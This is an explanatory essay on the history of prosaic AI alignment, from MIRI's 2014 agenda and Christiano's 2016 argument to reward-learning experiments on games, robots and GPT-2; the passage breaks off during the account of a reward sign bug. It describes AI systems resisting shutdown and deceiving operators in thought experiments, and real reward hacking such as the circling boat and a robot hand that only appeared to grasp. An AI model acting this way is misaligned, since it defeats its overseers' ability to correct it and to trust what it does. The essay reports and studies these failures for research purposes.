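# Prosaic AI alignment and the argument that releasing models is safety work

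## What was the alignment problem thought to be in 2016?

Artificial intelligence (AI) alignment is the task of making an AI system try to do what its operators or users want. The definition concerns what the system aims at, so an aligned system can still make mistakes. For example, an assistant who buys apples for an employer who prefers oranges has the right aim if he believed the employer wanted apples. A system that can accurately predict what people want but pursues something else is more worrying.

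Prosaic AI alignment is alignment research that assumes people will build advanced AI from known techniques, without any qualitatively new idea about how intelligence works. The researcher Paul Christiano made the case for it in a November 2016 essay. By 2025 OpenAI, the company behind ChatGPT, was arguing that releasing AI models to the public helps make later models safe. Both arguments depend on the idea that people can learn about a dangerous future system by working with a present one. Many people who worried about AI before 2016 had reasons to doubt this.

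### How a machine comes to pursue the wrong thing

A neural network is a mathematical function with a very large number of adjustable values. Programmers train it on examples rather than writing its rules themselves. They compare its output with the answer they want, adjust the values slightly with an algorithm that reduces the error, and repeat this many times. Deep learning means training networks that have many layers.

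The method finds whatever pattern fits the examples, which may not be the one the programmers intended. In *Alignment for Advanced Machine Learning Systems*, Taylor, Yudkowsky and colleagues retold a well-known story about a network that the US army built to tell Soviet tanks from American ones. It did so well on so little data that the researchers grew suspicious. They found that every photograph of a Soviet tank had been taken on a sunny day and every photograph of an American tank on a cloudy one, and the network had learned to measure brightness. The story may never have happened, but the paper also included a similar case that the computer scientist Tom Dietterich had described from his own laboratory, where a program was trained to sort bugs on microscope slides. The staff had prepared the slides for each type of bug on a different day, and the program learned to sort them by the size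 of the bubbles in the slides.

In reinforcement learning (RL), a system learns by trying actions rather than by copying correct answers. It receives a number, called reward, and training makes the actions that earned a high reward more likely. For a video game, the reward can be the score. Taylor and colleagues noted that if the learner finds a glitch that yields enormous scores, it will switch to exploiting the glitch and ignore the parts of the game that interest the programmers. Greater ability can make this worse, since a more capable learner finds more glitches.

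For alignment itself, Nate Soares offered a plain example in a talk at Google. Soares was then executive director of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a research organisation in Berkeley, California. In the transcript, MIRI's *Ensuring smarter-than-human intelligence has a positive outcome*, he borrows the scene from the film *Fantasia* in which Mickey Mouse enchants a broom to fill a cauldron. Suppose that the broom runs a program that looks for the action with the highest expected score, where the score is

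$$U = \begin{cases} 1 & \text{if the cauldron is full} \\ 0 & \text{if it is empty} \end{cases}$$

The function leaves out everything else Mickey cares about, such as a dry workshop and nobody getting killed. It also never gives the broom a reason to stop. If the program puts the chance that the cauldron is full at 99.9%, one more bucket might raise that figure a little, so the broom fetches another. When Mickey tries to halt the broom, a program that predicts consequences well enough will favour actions that prevent the halt, because a halted broom has a lower expected score. The broom is pursuing exactly the objective Mickey wrote down, and Soares stressed that none of this is rebellion.

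### Why many writers expected only one attempt

In *Agent Foundations for Aligning Machine Intelligence with Human Interests*, Soares and Fallenstein (2014) observed that people could correct the AI systems of the time by simply shutting them down and changing their source code. They did not expect this to work on a "superintelligence", a system smarter than the best human minds in practically every field.

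Their argument was roughly that almost any goal is easier to reach with more resources, and that a system is less likely to reach its current goal if someone replaces that goal. Operators who discover a flaw in the goal will want to replace it, so the system has an incentive to deceive them and resist correction, whatever its goal is, unless its designers have taken special care to remove that incentive. A weak system with this incentive is a nuisance, but a superintelligent one might acquire new hardware, rewrite its software or create other programs to act for it, which would leave its makers with little control.

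The practical conclusion was older than this form of the argument. In *Existential Risks* (2002), Nick Bostrom, a philosopher at Oxford, considered dangers that could destroy humanity or permanently reduce its potential. He held that the approach to them "cannot be one of trial-and-error", because there would be no opportunity to learn from the error. The dangers included nuclear war and engineered viruses. A badly programmed superintelligence took up one short entry, in which people ask a machine to solve a mathematical problem and it turns all the matter in the solar system into a calculating device.

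In 2014 Bostrom published *Superintelligence*, and the idea that people would get only one attempt at alignment reached the general press. Reason's review of the book, *Will Superintelligent Machines Destroy Humanity?*, explained that an AI would resist changes to its final goals once it was running, so its makers would get only one chance to set them. A commentary from IEET, an institute for technology ethics, described Bostrom's two kinds of precaution: limiting what the system can do, and selecting what it is motivated to do. Alignment belongs to the second kind. Either precaution had to be in place before the system became superintelligent, because afterwards it might have a decisive advantage over people. In July 2016 the Financial Times' *Artificial intelligence*, a profile of Bostrom, still presented the problem as one that humankind had a single chance to get right. The phrase "first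 critical try" means the first occasion on which a failure of alignment would be irreversible.

Soares and Fallenstein used a 2002 experiment by Jon Bird and Paul Layzell to show why testing a system thoroughly beforehand might not be enough. Bird and Layzell set a simple search program to evolve an electronic oscillator, a circuit that produces a regular signal. The program instead turned the tracks on the circuit board into a crude radio, which picked up and amplified signals from nearby computers. A test on a simulated board with only the features that seemed relevant would not have shown this. Taylor and colleagues added that a learner able to represent its programmers' beliefs has an incentive to conceal defects in its objective. Soares, in MIRI's transcript, compared the situation to a space probe, which engineers can correct in flight only if the antenna, the receiver and the code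 that installs the corrections already work.

These arguments all relied on analogy and deduction. Nobody had observed a system of the relevant kind, and the radio experiment involved a very simple program that nobody had trouble switching off. Even if such systems would have bad incentives, the conclusion follows only if they are capable enough to act on them before anyone has found and corrected the same fault in a weaker system. Bostrom explicitly assumed an "enormous intellectual advantage" in his 2002 example, and Soares expected large and rapid gains in ability. How far the conclusion holds if ability grows gradually became one of the main disputes in the field.

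### What could anyone work on?

The first-try worry left researchers in a difficult position because the system that mattered did not exist, and nobody knew whether it would be a neural network, a logical reasoner or something not yet invented. Researchers could experiment on existing programs, but these were far too weak to deceive an operator or resist a shutdown, so it was unclear what the results implied for programs that could. If an experiment on the real system went wrong, there might be no chance to run another. Soares and Fallenstein conceded much of this, writing that without working designs for smarter-than-human systems, it was "difficult if not impossible to begin most of that work in advance".

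MIRI responded by doing mathematics about idealised agents. Open Philanthropy's *Conversation about MIRI strategy* (2013) records that in October 2013 Eliezer Yudkowsky, the institute's best-known researcher, described the plan as gathering people who could map out the theoretical problems and finding the money to fund them. The resulting programme appeared on 23 December 2014, when MIRI's *Our new technical research agenda overview* (2014) announced Soares and Fallenstein's paper under an earlier title.

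Soares and Fallenstein justified their approach with the history of computer chess. In 1836 Edgar Allan Poe argued that no machine could play chess, because the position on the board doesn't determine the next move. In 1950 Claude Shannon described how an ideal machine would do it, by listing every possible continuation as a branching tree and working backwards from the ends. No computer can build the whole tree, but the description shows what practical programs approximate, and without it one could hardly justify trusting their shortcuts. Soares and Fallenstein wanted an equivalent description for intelligence in general.

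Their problems were therefore abstract. Ray Solomonoff had defined an ideal predictor in 1964, but it stands outside the world it predicts. A real machine is part of its world, so they asked what ideal prediction looks like from the inside. They also asked how an agent should choose when it faces an exact copy of itself, which is bound to make the same choice, and how an agent can trust a smarter successor if it cannot work out in advance what the successor will do.

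The problem of the off switch gives the flavour of the work. Give the system one score for its normal task and another for being suspended, and let a button decide which of them counts. A system that finds one score easier to earn than the other now has a reason to press the button or to guard it. One proposed repair adds a constant to the suspension score:

$$\theta = \max \mathbb{E}[U_{\text{normal}}] - \max \mathbb{E}[U_{\text{suspend}}]$$

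Each term is the best expected score the system can reach under that objective. If the best plan for the task has an expected score of 0.9 and the best plan for suspension has 1, then θ is −0.1 and the system expects 0.9 whether or not the button is pressed. It therefore gains nothing by tampering with the button or by keeping it connected. According to Soares's talk, such a system would let a software update delete the button's code as useless, or build helper programs that ignored the button. MIRI had found no rule that let operators switch the system's objective, gave the system no incentive to cause or prevent the switch, and also led it to keep the button working.

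An advantage of this kind of work was that it did not depend on guessing how smarter-than-human systems would be designed. Soares and Fallenstein thought it would help whether those systems arrived in ten years or in a hundred. But they wanted to know both precisely what problem a system should solve and why a particular practical system could be expected to solve it. The work could answer only the first question, and they accepted that the second had to wait until practical systems existed.

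The other common answer was to postpone all the work. Soares and Fallenstein themselves described superintelligence as "still firmly in the domain of futurism", and work done too early might prove irrelevant once the design was known. Ordinary engineering might also solve the problem along the way, as people learned to keep self-driving cars from crashing. Soares and Fallenstein replied that making no preparations was much riskier than wasting some effort. They also feared that developers might reach superintelligence with methods that worked for reasons nobody understood, in which case the theory needed for safety would not emerge by itself. This is a fair reply to anyone who wanted to do nothing, but it does not establish that the mathematics of 2014 was the right preparation.

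An early commenter on *MIRI's technical research agenda*, a discussion on the web forum LessWrong, doubted that anyone could develop a useful theory of safety before advanced capability existed. The commenter argued that safety and capability would have to evolve together, and that even a primitive prototype was immensely valuable for thinking about safety.

### Deep learning and the organisations in 2016

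By 2016, deep learning systems could write captions for photographs with what Taylor and colleagues called remarkably high accuracy, play a wide variety of Atari video games well, and beat a world champion at Go. The last two results came from DeepMind, a London laboratory that Google had bought in 2014. OpenAI's founders had announced it in December 2015 as a non-profit research laboratory. MIRI was the oldest of the three and the only one that did not build leading AI systems. Under its former name, the Singularity Institute, it had aimed to prevent a catastrophe from an "intelligence explosion". In *Reducing Long-Term Catastrophic Risks from Artificial Intelligence*, Yudkowsky, Salamon and colleagues traced this idea to I. J. Good, who proposed in 1965 that machines would one day improve themselves and leave human intelligence far behind.

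The new results were already changing what safety researchers did. In 2016 a group from Google Brain (another Google laboratory), OpenAI and Stanford published *Concrete Problems in AI Safety*, which called for experiments on practical faults in existing learning systems; Christiano was one of its authors. Taylor and colleagues, who worked at MIRI, also turned to systems that resembled current machine learning, but they set a strict condition. A solution had to go on working in systems far more capable than any that existed, and one that relied on the system's failing to discover some fact or think of some strategy was not good enough. This is the problem of transfer, the extent to which a lesson from one system holds for a later one. Christiano's essay appeared that November, and the main events after it ran as follows:

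- **November 2016:** Christiano argues that work on aligning advanced AI can begin at once, with known techniques.
- **June 2017:** Researchers at OpenAI and DeepMind train RL systems on people's judgements of which behaviour is better.
- **February to November 2019:** OpenAI publishes GPT-2, a program that generates text, in stages, beginning with the smallest version.
- **January 2022:** OpenAI gives its paying customers InstructGPT, a text model that it trained on human preferences.
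- **November 2022:** OpenAI opens ChatGPT to the public.
- **2025:** OpenAI claims that deployment aids safety.
- **2026:** Failures during OpenAI's own training and testing put that claim under strain.

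## What did Christiano's 2016 argument say about working on current systems?

In an essay published on 19 November 2016, Christiano argued that researchers might already know what advanced AI would look like, because the techniques of the time might be enough to build it. Many people who worried about advanced AI thought that researchers could do little until they knew this. In his view, if existing techniques were enough, researchers could immediately start studying how to align systems that use them. If they found that they could do nothing useful, he thought that would be a bad sign rather than a reason to wait.

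### Prosaic AGI

Artificial general intelligence (AGI) usually means AI that can do most of the intellectual work that people do. Christiano called AGI "prosaic" if it could replicate human behaviour but involved no qualitatively new ideas about how intelligence works. Its makers would still have to choose the network's architecture, the training algorithm and many other details. But a programmer in 2016 could already write code that might, with enough computing power and a lot of fiddling, use reinforcement learning to outperform people. "Prosaic" describes only how people build the system, so a prosaic AGI could surpass people, and Christiano was mainly concerned with systems that do.

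Christiano put the chance that people would build prosaic AGI at more than 10%. He saw no convincing argument against it, and over the previous thirty years learning algorithms with plenty of data and computing power had done surprisingly well compared with methods that required their designers to understand how to think. The estimate was informal, but his argument only needed the chance to be large enough to be worth preparing for.

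### A company run by reinforcement learning

Christiano expected people to train a superhuman prosaic system by reinforcement learning, because other methods would need new ideas to exceed human performance. For instance, a system that learns by copying people has nobody to copy once it is better than they are.

Christiano's example was a decentralised autonomous organisation, a company run by software without human managers, whose reward is its profit. If RL became powerful enough, such a company could beat human firms at making and selling cheaper widgets, but also at influencing government policy and at extorting or manipulating people. It could do all of this without any fault in the program, because all of it can raise profits.

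The arrangement might work well for a while. The shareholders can collect the value the company creates as long as they control its computers and reward signal. If existing laws and institutions can also govern the company, it probably benefits people in general, even if it reinvests all its profits. Christiano worried about what would happen once such companies became much more powerful than their owners and the police. A computer can easily calculate profit, but shareholders want more than a high profit figure, and nobody knew how to use RL to "actually interpret and implement human wishes".

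A later reader of the essay objected that a trained system does not necessarily pursue reward. Reward determines how training changes the system, and those changes might produce all sorts of aims. Christiano agreed that a system could earn a high reward in training without trying to earn it. But this does not solve the problem of choosing rewards that produce the right aims. The company in his example might pursue something other than profit, and its shareholders would be no better off.

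### Holding powerful systems back

Developers could refuse to let such systems act on their own, or limit them enough to keep control. Christiano thought this would leave the world in a precarious position. Anyone who skimped on the restraints would gain an economic advantage, and some people might prefer a world that RL systems dominate. If the systems were very powerful, a few defectors could quickly overtake the majority who kept the restraints in place.

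He compared this to nuclear weapons and thought people would probably manage it. The danger would be greater if AI progressed surprisingly fast, if alignment proved surprisingly hard, or if politics were tense at the time. Because he saw few plausible ways for humanity to permanently damage its future, he was very unhappy to accept a significant risk from one of them. An efficient method of alignment would reduce the temptation to defect, since developers could then have a powerful system without giving up control of it.

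### Why waiting would gain little

Christiano's central claim was that aligning prosaic AGI was "nearly as tractable today" as it would be with the finished system available. He knew of many approaches to alignment, but none that anyone could turn into working code. Researchers needed good ideas before they would know which experiments to run. In his view, these approaches depended only weakly on details people would learn by building AGI, such as the network's exact architecture or the best optimisation method. He thought that finding even one plausible approach that worked regardless of those details would be a big accomplishment.

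He then considered an extreme case, in which each possible design requires a completely different approach to alignment. Suppose that an hour of work is worth 1 if it fits the design that people eventually build and 0 if it does not. Researchers who do not know the design do best to work on the likeliest one, so the expected value of an hour is the probability of that design, $p_{\max}$. Researchers who know the design get 1 from every hour. Knowing it in advance therefore speeds up the work by a factor of at most

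$$\frac{1}{p_{\max}}$$

With four equally likely designs, $p_{\max}$ is 1/4 and the factor is 4. If one design has a probability of 50%, the factor is only 2, no matter how many other designs there are.

One reader asked whether the formula should use the least likely possibility instead. If a group spreads its effort over the designs in proportion to their probabilities, and people then build a design to which the group had given 5%, only a twentieth of its work was useful. The group would have been 20 times as effective if it had known which design to work on. Christiano replied that he had in mind the first unit of effort, which goes to the most likely possibility. The bound concerns expected value, and he agreed that unlucky researchers could do far worse.

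Christiano thought that the details most likely to matter were large decisions about architecture, where there are fewer options. He guessed that someone asked in 1990 to describe prosaic AGI could have assigned a 20–40% probability to the group of designs he had in mind in 2016. By the same formula, ignorance would have slowed that person by at most a factor of 2.5 to 5. This guess is easier to make after seeing how those 26 years turned out.

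Building the system would also produce experimental data. Christiano accepted that having AGI to study might let researchers work several times more efficiently, but he did not think it would take them from "we have no idea how to proceed" to "now we get it". This claim is harder to support than the formula, which covers only possibilities that someone can list beforehand, because an experiment may reveal a problem that nobody had listed. Christiano's definition rules out surprises about the nature of intelligence, but a system that contains no new ideas can still behave in a way that nobody predicted. For example, Bird and Layzell used a simple search program to try to produce an oscillator, and it built a radio instead.

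### How much should a 10% chance count?

Christiano wanted prosaic AGI to be the largest focus of alignment research even if its chance was only 10%, partly because of timing. If prosaic AGI is possible, he saw a significant chance of roughly human-level AI within 10 to 20 years, between 2026 and 2036. If AI arrives early, people will have done less alignment work beforehand, so each extra hour should matter more. He guessed that an hour of work would be perhaps ten times as important if AI arrived within 15 years as it would be if AI arrived later.

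To see how these two figures combine, suppose that the chance of prosaic AGI is exactly 10%, that it always arrives early, and that every other kind of AGI arrives late. These assumptions are for illustration and do not come from the essay. The prosaic share of the total importance is then

$$\frac{0.1 \times 10}{0.1 \times 10 + 0.9 \times 1} = \frac{1}{1.9} \approx 53\%$$

A one-in-ten possibility would therefore account for just over half of the total weight. This share depends heavily on timing. If only half of the prosaic cases are early, it falls to about 38%. If prosaic AGI is no more likely to be early than any other kind, the extra weight cancels out and the share returns to 10%. Christiano claimed that prosaic AGI was much more probable if AI came soon, which seems reasonable because a new idea about intelligence would take time to find.

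He also argued that the work would be useful even if AGI turned out to need a new idea. AGI would probably still use many of the same techniques, so people would have to deal with any alignment difficulties those techniques caused. He thought working with a concrete model was one of the best ways to make progress, even for researchers who were sure that at least one qualitative change was coming.

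Christiano's argument is mainly that problems carry over from current systems to later ones, which is easier to defend than the claim that solutions do. Any later system that learns by RL will still need a reward, so choosing a good one will still be difficult. But a method of choosing rewards that works for a weak system might fail for one that can deceive the people who assess it. Christiano offered no experiment or historical case to show how far solutions would transfer.

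### Research without releasing products

Christiano proposed research on known techniques, which researchers could do without giving the public access to the systems. In this argument, he did not recommend releasing AI products or discuss customers, public access or what developers might learn from how people use a system.

His view of learning by building also makes the essay harder to use as a justification for deployment. If even the finished AGI would make alignment work only several times more efficient, there is less reason to hurry towards it for what people could learn from it. OpenAI's later case for releasing models depends much more on lessons that people can get only from systems in use.

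In *AI alignment topics*, an undated note on research funding, Christiano asked for work that advances alignment more than it advances AI in general. He presumably did not think, then, that all progress in AI helped alignment equally. Someone could accept everything he wrote about prosaic AGI and still think that developers should not release their most capable models.

### Could anyone align such a system?

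Some researchers, especially at MIRI, thought that aligning prosaic AGI was probably infeasible. They believed the most likely way to build an aligned AI was to understand intelligence much more deeply, and that people who built AGI without that understanding would be in serious trouble.

Christiano replied that nobody should be confident that prosaic alignment is impossible. Showing that a problem has no solution requires ruling out every possible solution, just as showing that a computer system is secure requires ruling out every possible attack. The arguments against prosaic alignment fell far short of that standard.

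Christiano also thought it would be useful to learn that prosaic AGI cannot be aligned. If it can't, people will not be able to catch up on alignment quickly after building it, and avoiding a catastrophe will depend on agreements between developers. He expected AI researchers to need very strong evidence of this before they seriously considered building AI in another way. He thought the work was also worthwhile if alignment is very easy, because researchers should then be able to find at least a candidate solution soon and move on to other things.

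The reply works well against someone who claims to know that the research is hopeless. It is weaker if years of work produce neither a solution nor a convincing reason why none exists. Developers might then treat a method that works on current systems as good enough, and nobody would have the evidence to persuade them to stop.

### MIRI's programme for learning systems

MIRI had published its own programme for systems like those of 2016. Taylor and colleagues imagined a team that asks a machine-learning system for a plan to find a cure for Parkinson's disease. The team might approve of a plan to rent computers and search through possible remedies, but disapprove of a plan to build many robotic laboratories that run experiments quickly while badly damaging the biosphere. Researchers could try to make it easier to specify what the team wants, or try to design systems that avoid serious harm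 even when the specification is slightly wrong.

The programme had eight topics. One was how to measure a plan's side effects so that a system has a reason to keep them small. Another was how to build a system that stops once it has achieved its goal fairly well. Others included how to imitate a human expert reliably and how to train a system to act in ways that help a person assess its work.

The paper went into more detail on how a system could detect that its examples fit more than one rule. In the story about the tanks, two rules fit the photographs, one based on the type of tank and the other on the brightness of the picture. An "active learner" keeps every rule that fits and looks for cases where those rules give different answers. It might pick out an unlabelled photograph of an American tank on a sunny day and have a person label it, which would eliminate the brightness rule.

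Taylor and colleagues thought that existing versions of this method made assumptions that were far too strong. These versions usually required either a very simple set of possible rules or future cases that resembled the training examples in a known way. The Soviet army could break the second assumption by disguising its tanks once it learned about the detector. Another existing method gives a set of possible answers that contains the right one about 95% of the time, but this was also not enough for systems in which a single error could do great harm. Taylor and colleagues wanted guarantees such as "After a certain period, the system makes zero significant mistakes".

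Christiano's work and MIRI's overlapped more than the later dispute might suggest. Conversations with him had inspired some of the eight topics. Taylor and colleagues also cited him in support of their condition about far more capable systems. If alignment techniques do not meet it, a large gap will open between what people can do safely with AI and what they can do efficiently. Taylor and colleagues valued the experimental approach of *Concrete Problems in AI Safety*, but they spent more of their effort on directions researchers had barely explored.

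### The dispute over "messy" AI

The disagreement with MIRI continued after the essay. Jessica Taylor, the paper's first author, tried to set out both positions in an online forum. She called an AI "messy" if its makers find it by a process such as gradient descent, the usual algorithm for reducing a neural network's errors, and "principled" if it follows from a theory resembling probability theory. She thought both sides shared MIRI's basic worries about resource-seeking and deception, and agreed that patching individual faults would not remove the underlying problem. They disagreed about which kind of system to work on.

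To illustrate MIRI's side, she used the method of working backwards through a game, as in Shannon's account of chess. People do not play like this, but they can imagine an ideal player who does, so they can understand why a program that uses the method chose its move. A neural network that predicts whether mathematical statements are true does not give them this kind of explanation. It may predict well, but people are still as confused as before about how to reason about an unproved statement. If nobody understands how a system reasons, it is hard to see how anyone could justify calling it aligned.

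Christiano's argument, as she described it, started from the premise that safety researchers were a small part of the field and were unlikely to invent the most capable AI themselves. An aligned system would therefore have to use whatever techniques worked best, or less careful developers would build more capable ones. He wanted a general way to turn any capable system into an aligned one of about the same ability. He also believed that most technical problems either have a solution or are impossible for a reason that people can find, so researchers should look for both. The success of deep learning suggested to him that good reasoning might be as messy as biology, and that machines would have to learn it.

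He also proposed a way for people to supervise a system that does far more work than they do. If they check only a small fraction of its decisions, they can spend a day on a decision that took the system one second. Taylor suggested that $X$ units of human work might be enough to oversee something like $X^{3/2}$ units of the machine's work, so 100 hours would cover 1,000. The cleanest mathematical example was impractical, but people could in principle go further by using other AI systems to help them check.

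Wei Dai, another participant in these discussions, was more pessimistic than either side. He expected an aligned AI to be more complicated than an unaligned one and therefore to take more effort to design, maintain and protect from attack. Christiano accepted that alignment would take extra effort, but he hoped this would grow more slowly than the effort of building the system itself and so become a smaller share of the total as systems improved. Dai also doubted that anyone would find a fundamental reason why alignment was impossible. He thought a negative result would cover only a tiny fraction of possible designs, and developers would assume that some other design was safe. Christiano thought it would be enough to persuade them that one line of research was dangerous.

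Christiano already had a possible example in a program that could build a model of how people judge translations and then search for the translation that the model rates highest. He conceded that this kind of design might be an insurmountable obstacle, in which case his most ambitious goal was impossible. This concession matters because the 2017 experiments also used a model of human judgement as the objective.

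Another participant thought the contrast between messy and principled AI was false, because either kind of solution would need a precise account of what "aligned" means and strong reasons to believe that the system fits it. That left a choice between adapting the algorithms everyone else was using and inventing new ones. Christiano planned to have a person train each system with several copies of the current one as assistants, so that the overseer always stayed ahead of the system in training. In *Challenges to Christiano’s capability amplification proposal*, Yudkowsky complained, among other things, that he could see no concrete version in which all the parts worked together, and that Christiano's answers to one objection seemed to make other difficulties worse. The argument continued in November 2021, when evhub (2021) defended the approach in *A positive case for how we might succeed at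 prosaic AI alignment* and Yudkowsky replied in the comments. By then the disagreement no longer divided MIRI neatly from everyone else, since evhub was Evan Hubinger, who worked there.

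## How did alignment experiments move from video games to paying customers?

Christiano and several colleagues began running experiments long before anyone had settled the argument with MIRI. Between 2016 and 2022, the experiments moved from a simulated boat to a text model that OpenAI sold to businesses. The basic method changed surprisingly little after 2017, but by 2022 different people would suffer if it went wrong.

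### A cleaning robot and a racing boat

In *Concrete Problems in AI Safety* (2016), Amodei, Olah and colleagues described five problems that researchers could study on existing machine-learning systems. All five concerned accidents, in which a designer has a task in mind but the system does something harmful and unexpected. Amodei and his colleagues thought discussions of superintelligence often became needlessly speculative.

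"Concrete Problems in AI Safety" uses an imaginary office-cleaning robot as its running example. The robot might cause a harmful side effect, such as knocking over a vase because this lets it clean faster. If its reward depends on seeing no mess, it might switch off its camera. This is reward hacking, where a system earns a high reward in a way that defeats the designer's purpose. The robot might throw away someone's phone because nobody has time to check all its decisions. It might put a wet mop into an electrical socket while trying new ways to mop. And if it learned to clean in a factory, it might use the same harsh chemicals in the office.

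Designers could usually correct such faults in the simple systems of the time without much harm. If a program that places adverts goes wrong, for example, the company loses some revenue until it replaces the program. Amodei and colleagues expected the faults to become more serious as systems grew more complicated and acted over longer periods. They noted that reward hacking had already appeared in many unrelated settings, including the circuit that turned itself into a radio, and suspected that it had general causes. This is a good reason to expect the problems in later systems, but a weaker reason to expect the same remedies to work. *Concrete Problems in AI Safety, Revisited* (2024) later matched three of the five problems to real cases and looked for aspects that existing frameworks had missed.

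OpenAI soon had a real example of reward hacking, which Jack Clark and Dario Amodei described in *Faulty reward functions in the wild* (2016). A program had learned to play CoastRunners, a boat-racing video game in which players earn points by hitting targets along the course. The game does not directly reward progress towards the finish, but OpenAI had assumed that the score would reflect the aim of finishing the race. The program instead found a lagoon with three targets that kept reappearing, and it steered in circles to hit them repeatedly. Its boat caught fire, crashed into other boats and went the wrong way, but it scored 20% more than human players on average.

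DeepMind (2020) later used the boat to illustrate a danger of "reward shaping" (giving a learner rewards on the way to its goal so that it learns faster). These rewards can change which behaviour is best. The targets in the lagoon gave the boat points again on every lap. If it had instead gained a point for each metre towards the finish and lost a point for each metre back, a full circle would have scored nothing.

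This failure wasted some of OpenAI's computing time and did little other harm, and anyone watching the screen could see that the boat was not racing. Clark and Amodei thought a very small amount of human feedback might have prevented it.

### Learning a reward from people's choices

*Deep Reinforcement Learning from Human Preferences* (Christiano, Leike and colleagues, 2017) tested this idea in a joint project between OpenAI and DeepMind. Christiano had written in his essay that nobody knew how to use RL to carry out human wishes. Even for an ordinary task like scrambling an egg, it is not clear how to write a formula that scores the result from a robot's sensor readings. If the robot has many joints and a body unlike a person's, people may not be able to demonstrate the right movements either, but they can often recognise good behaviour when they see it.

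A person could in principle score everything the robot does. This would take far too long, because RL systems may need hundreds or thousands of hours of experience. Christiano and colleagues therefore trained a second neural network, the reward model, to predict people's judgements and do most of the scoring for them. The method has four steps:

1. The agent, which is the program in training, acts in a game or simulation.
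2. A person watches two clips of its behaviour, each one or two seconds long, and chooses the better one. The person can also call them equally good or decline to compare them.
3. The researchers' software adjusts the reward model to fit the choices that people have made so far.
4. An ordinary RL algorithm trains the agent to earn a high reward from the reward model.

These steps run at the same time, so people keep seeing new clips as the agent's behaviour changes. The researchers asked people to compare clips rather than score each one because their comparisons were more consistent.

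To learn from a choice, the reward model needs a way to turn rewards into a prediction. It gives a reward to each moment in a clip, and these add up to a total, $R_1$ for the first clip and $R_2$ for the second. The predicted probability that a person prefers the first clip is

$$P(\text{first clip preferred}) = \frac{e^{R_1}}{e^{R_1} + e^{R_2}}$$

If the totals are 2 and 1, this gives $7.39/(7.39 + 2.72)$, or about 73%. Totals of 12 and 11 would give the same answer, since only the difference matters. In chess, the gap between two players' Elo ratings similarly gives the chance that one beats the other.

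Training then reduces an error equal to $-\ln$ of the probability the model gave to the person's choice. In the example, the error is about 0.31 if the person picks the first clip and 1.31 if they pick the second. A surprising choice therefore changes the reward model more. The researchers also allowed for careless answers by assuming that people choose at random 10% of the time, which lowers the prediction from 73% to about 71%.

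The researchers usually trained three reward models on different samples of people's choices and averaged their rewards. They then asked people about the pairs of clips on which the models disagreed most. On some tasks this worked worse than picking pairs at random, though it seems like a sensible way to save effort.

### How much feedback did it take?

Contractors read one or two sentences about a task and compared hundreds or thousands of pairs of clips. Each comparison took three to five seconds on average, so each experiment needed 30 minutes to five hours of human time. People gave feedback on less than 1% of the agent's interactions, or about 0.1% according to Christiano and colleagues' abstract in the conference proceedings.

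On eight simulated robotics tasks, agents trained on 700 choices per task nearly matched agents that learned from the real score. The seven Atari games were harder. With 5,500 human choices, the agents learned a good deal on most of them, but the Qbert agent never learned to beat the first level, and the researchers suspected that short clips of that game were confusing. In the driving game Enduro, human feedback worked better than the standard algorithm did with the real score. An agent that drives at random rarely overtakes another car, so it seldom learns what earns points, whereas people rewarded any progress towards overtaking. These comparisons are fairly rough because each human-feedback result came from a single training run.

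The method could also teach behaviour for which no score existed. The researchers taught a simulated one-legged robot to do repeated backflips with about 900 comparisons, which took less than an hour. In *learning from human preferences*, a post about the same work, Amodei, Christiano and Ray reported that a reward formula they wrote by hand produced a much less elegant backflip. DeepMind (2017) presented the method as a safety measure, because a goal that is even slightly wrong could lead to dangerous behaviour.

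Christiano and colleagues estimated that training an agent on an Atari game cost about $25 in computing and $36 in labour at the US minimum wage. These figures gave some support to Christiano's hope that alignment could be cheap, but companies faced no commercial pressure to do the tasks in these experiments, such as training a robot to do backflips.

### When the judge makes a mistake

The reward model can only learn what people reward, and people can be wrong about what they see. OpenAI's *learning from human preferences* describes a robot that was supposed to grasp an object but instead put its hand between the camera and the object, so that it only appeared to be grasping it. The researchers fixed this by adding thick white lines to the picture as visual cues.

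The robot tried various movements, an evaluator mistook one of them for a good grasp, and training made that movement more likely. This doesn't require the robot to have planned to deceive anyone. In the boat race, the agent exploited a badly chosen score, which a person watching could have corrected. With the robot hand, the person watching was the source of the error, so more feedback from the same camera would have made it worse. The researchers could fix the problem because they noticed it and knew what a real grasp looked like.

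Amodei and colleagues had considered a similar case in 2016, in which a cleaning robot might briefly please its owner by sweeping a mess under the rug. They expected the robot to avoid this if its real reward came from occasional, thorough inspections. That solution depends on an inspector who can find out the truth. A better view was enough for the robot hand, but it is less clear what would be enough for a system whose work no person can properly check.

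Another experiment showed why people had to keep giving feedback. When the researchers collected all their comparisons at the start of training, the agent playing Pong sometimes learned to avoid losing points but not to score them, so it played extremely long rallies that repeated the same sequence of shots. The reward model had learned only part of the aim from the early clips, and the agent's behaviour moved away from anything those clips had shown. This supports the idea that developers should keep learning from a system as it changes, which in 2017 they could do entirely within the laboratory.

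OpenAI conceded that the method was only as good as the evaluator's intuition about what looked correct. Amodei said in The Register's *OpenAI, DeepMind double team to make future AI machines safer* (2017) that the results were so far limited to very simple environments. If an experiment failed, the laboratories lost some computing time and the fees they had paid contractors.

### From backflips to sentences

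In *Fine-Tuning Language Models from Human Preferences* (2019), Ziegler, Stiennon and colleagues applied the method to GPT-2, a language model that OpenAI was publishing in stages that year. GPT-2 learned from a large collection of web pages to predict the next piece of text, and it can continue almost any passage. Fine-tuning means training such a model further for a particular purpose. The version in this experiment had 774 million parameters, the values that training adjusts.

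These researchers worked on language because they expected people to explain complicated wishes to AI systems in words, and because several of their proposals for supervising stronger systems relied on conversation between people and machines. The tasks they tried were continuing passages from books in a cheerful or vividly descriptive style and summarising news articles and Reddit posts. Labellers from Scale AI read four possible answers and chose the best.

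If a model cares only about a high score from the reward model, it can drift into text that scores well but makes no sense. In one test it produced strings such as "instantly easily easily easily!" The researchers therefore subtracted a penalty from the score $r$:

$$R = r - \beta \ln\frac{\pi}{\rho}$$

Here $\pi$ is the probability that the new model writes a given text, $\rho$ is the probability that the original model would write it, and $\beta$ sets the strength of the penalty. With $\beta$ at 0.1, a text that has become 100 times as likely loses about 0.46 from its score. The penalty keeps the new model close to ordinary language and to the kind of text used to train the reward model.

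After training on only 5,000 human choices, the model did well on the style tasks. Labellers preferred its continuations to the original model's 88% of the time for cheerfulness and 86% for descriptiveness.

### The night the sign was wrong

During the project, someone reorganised the code and introduced a bug that reversed the sign of the reward. This would usually produce incoherent text, which is easy to notice. But the same bug also reversed the sign of the penalty, so the model looked for text that people would rate badly while still staying close to natural language. In effect, it was maximising

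$$-r - \beta \ln\frac{\pi}{\rho}$$

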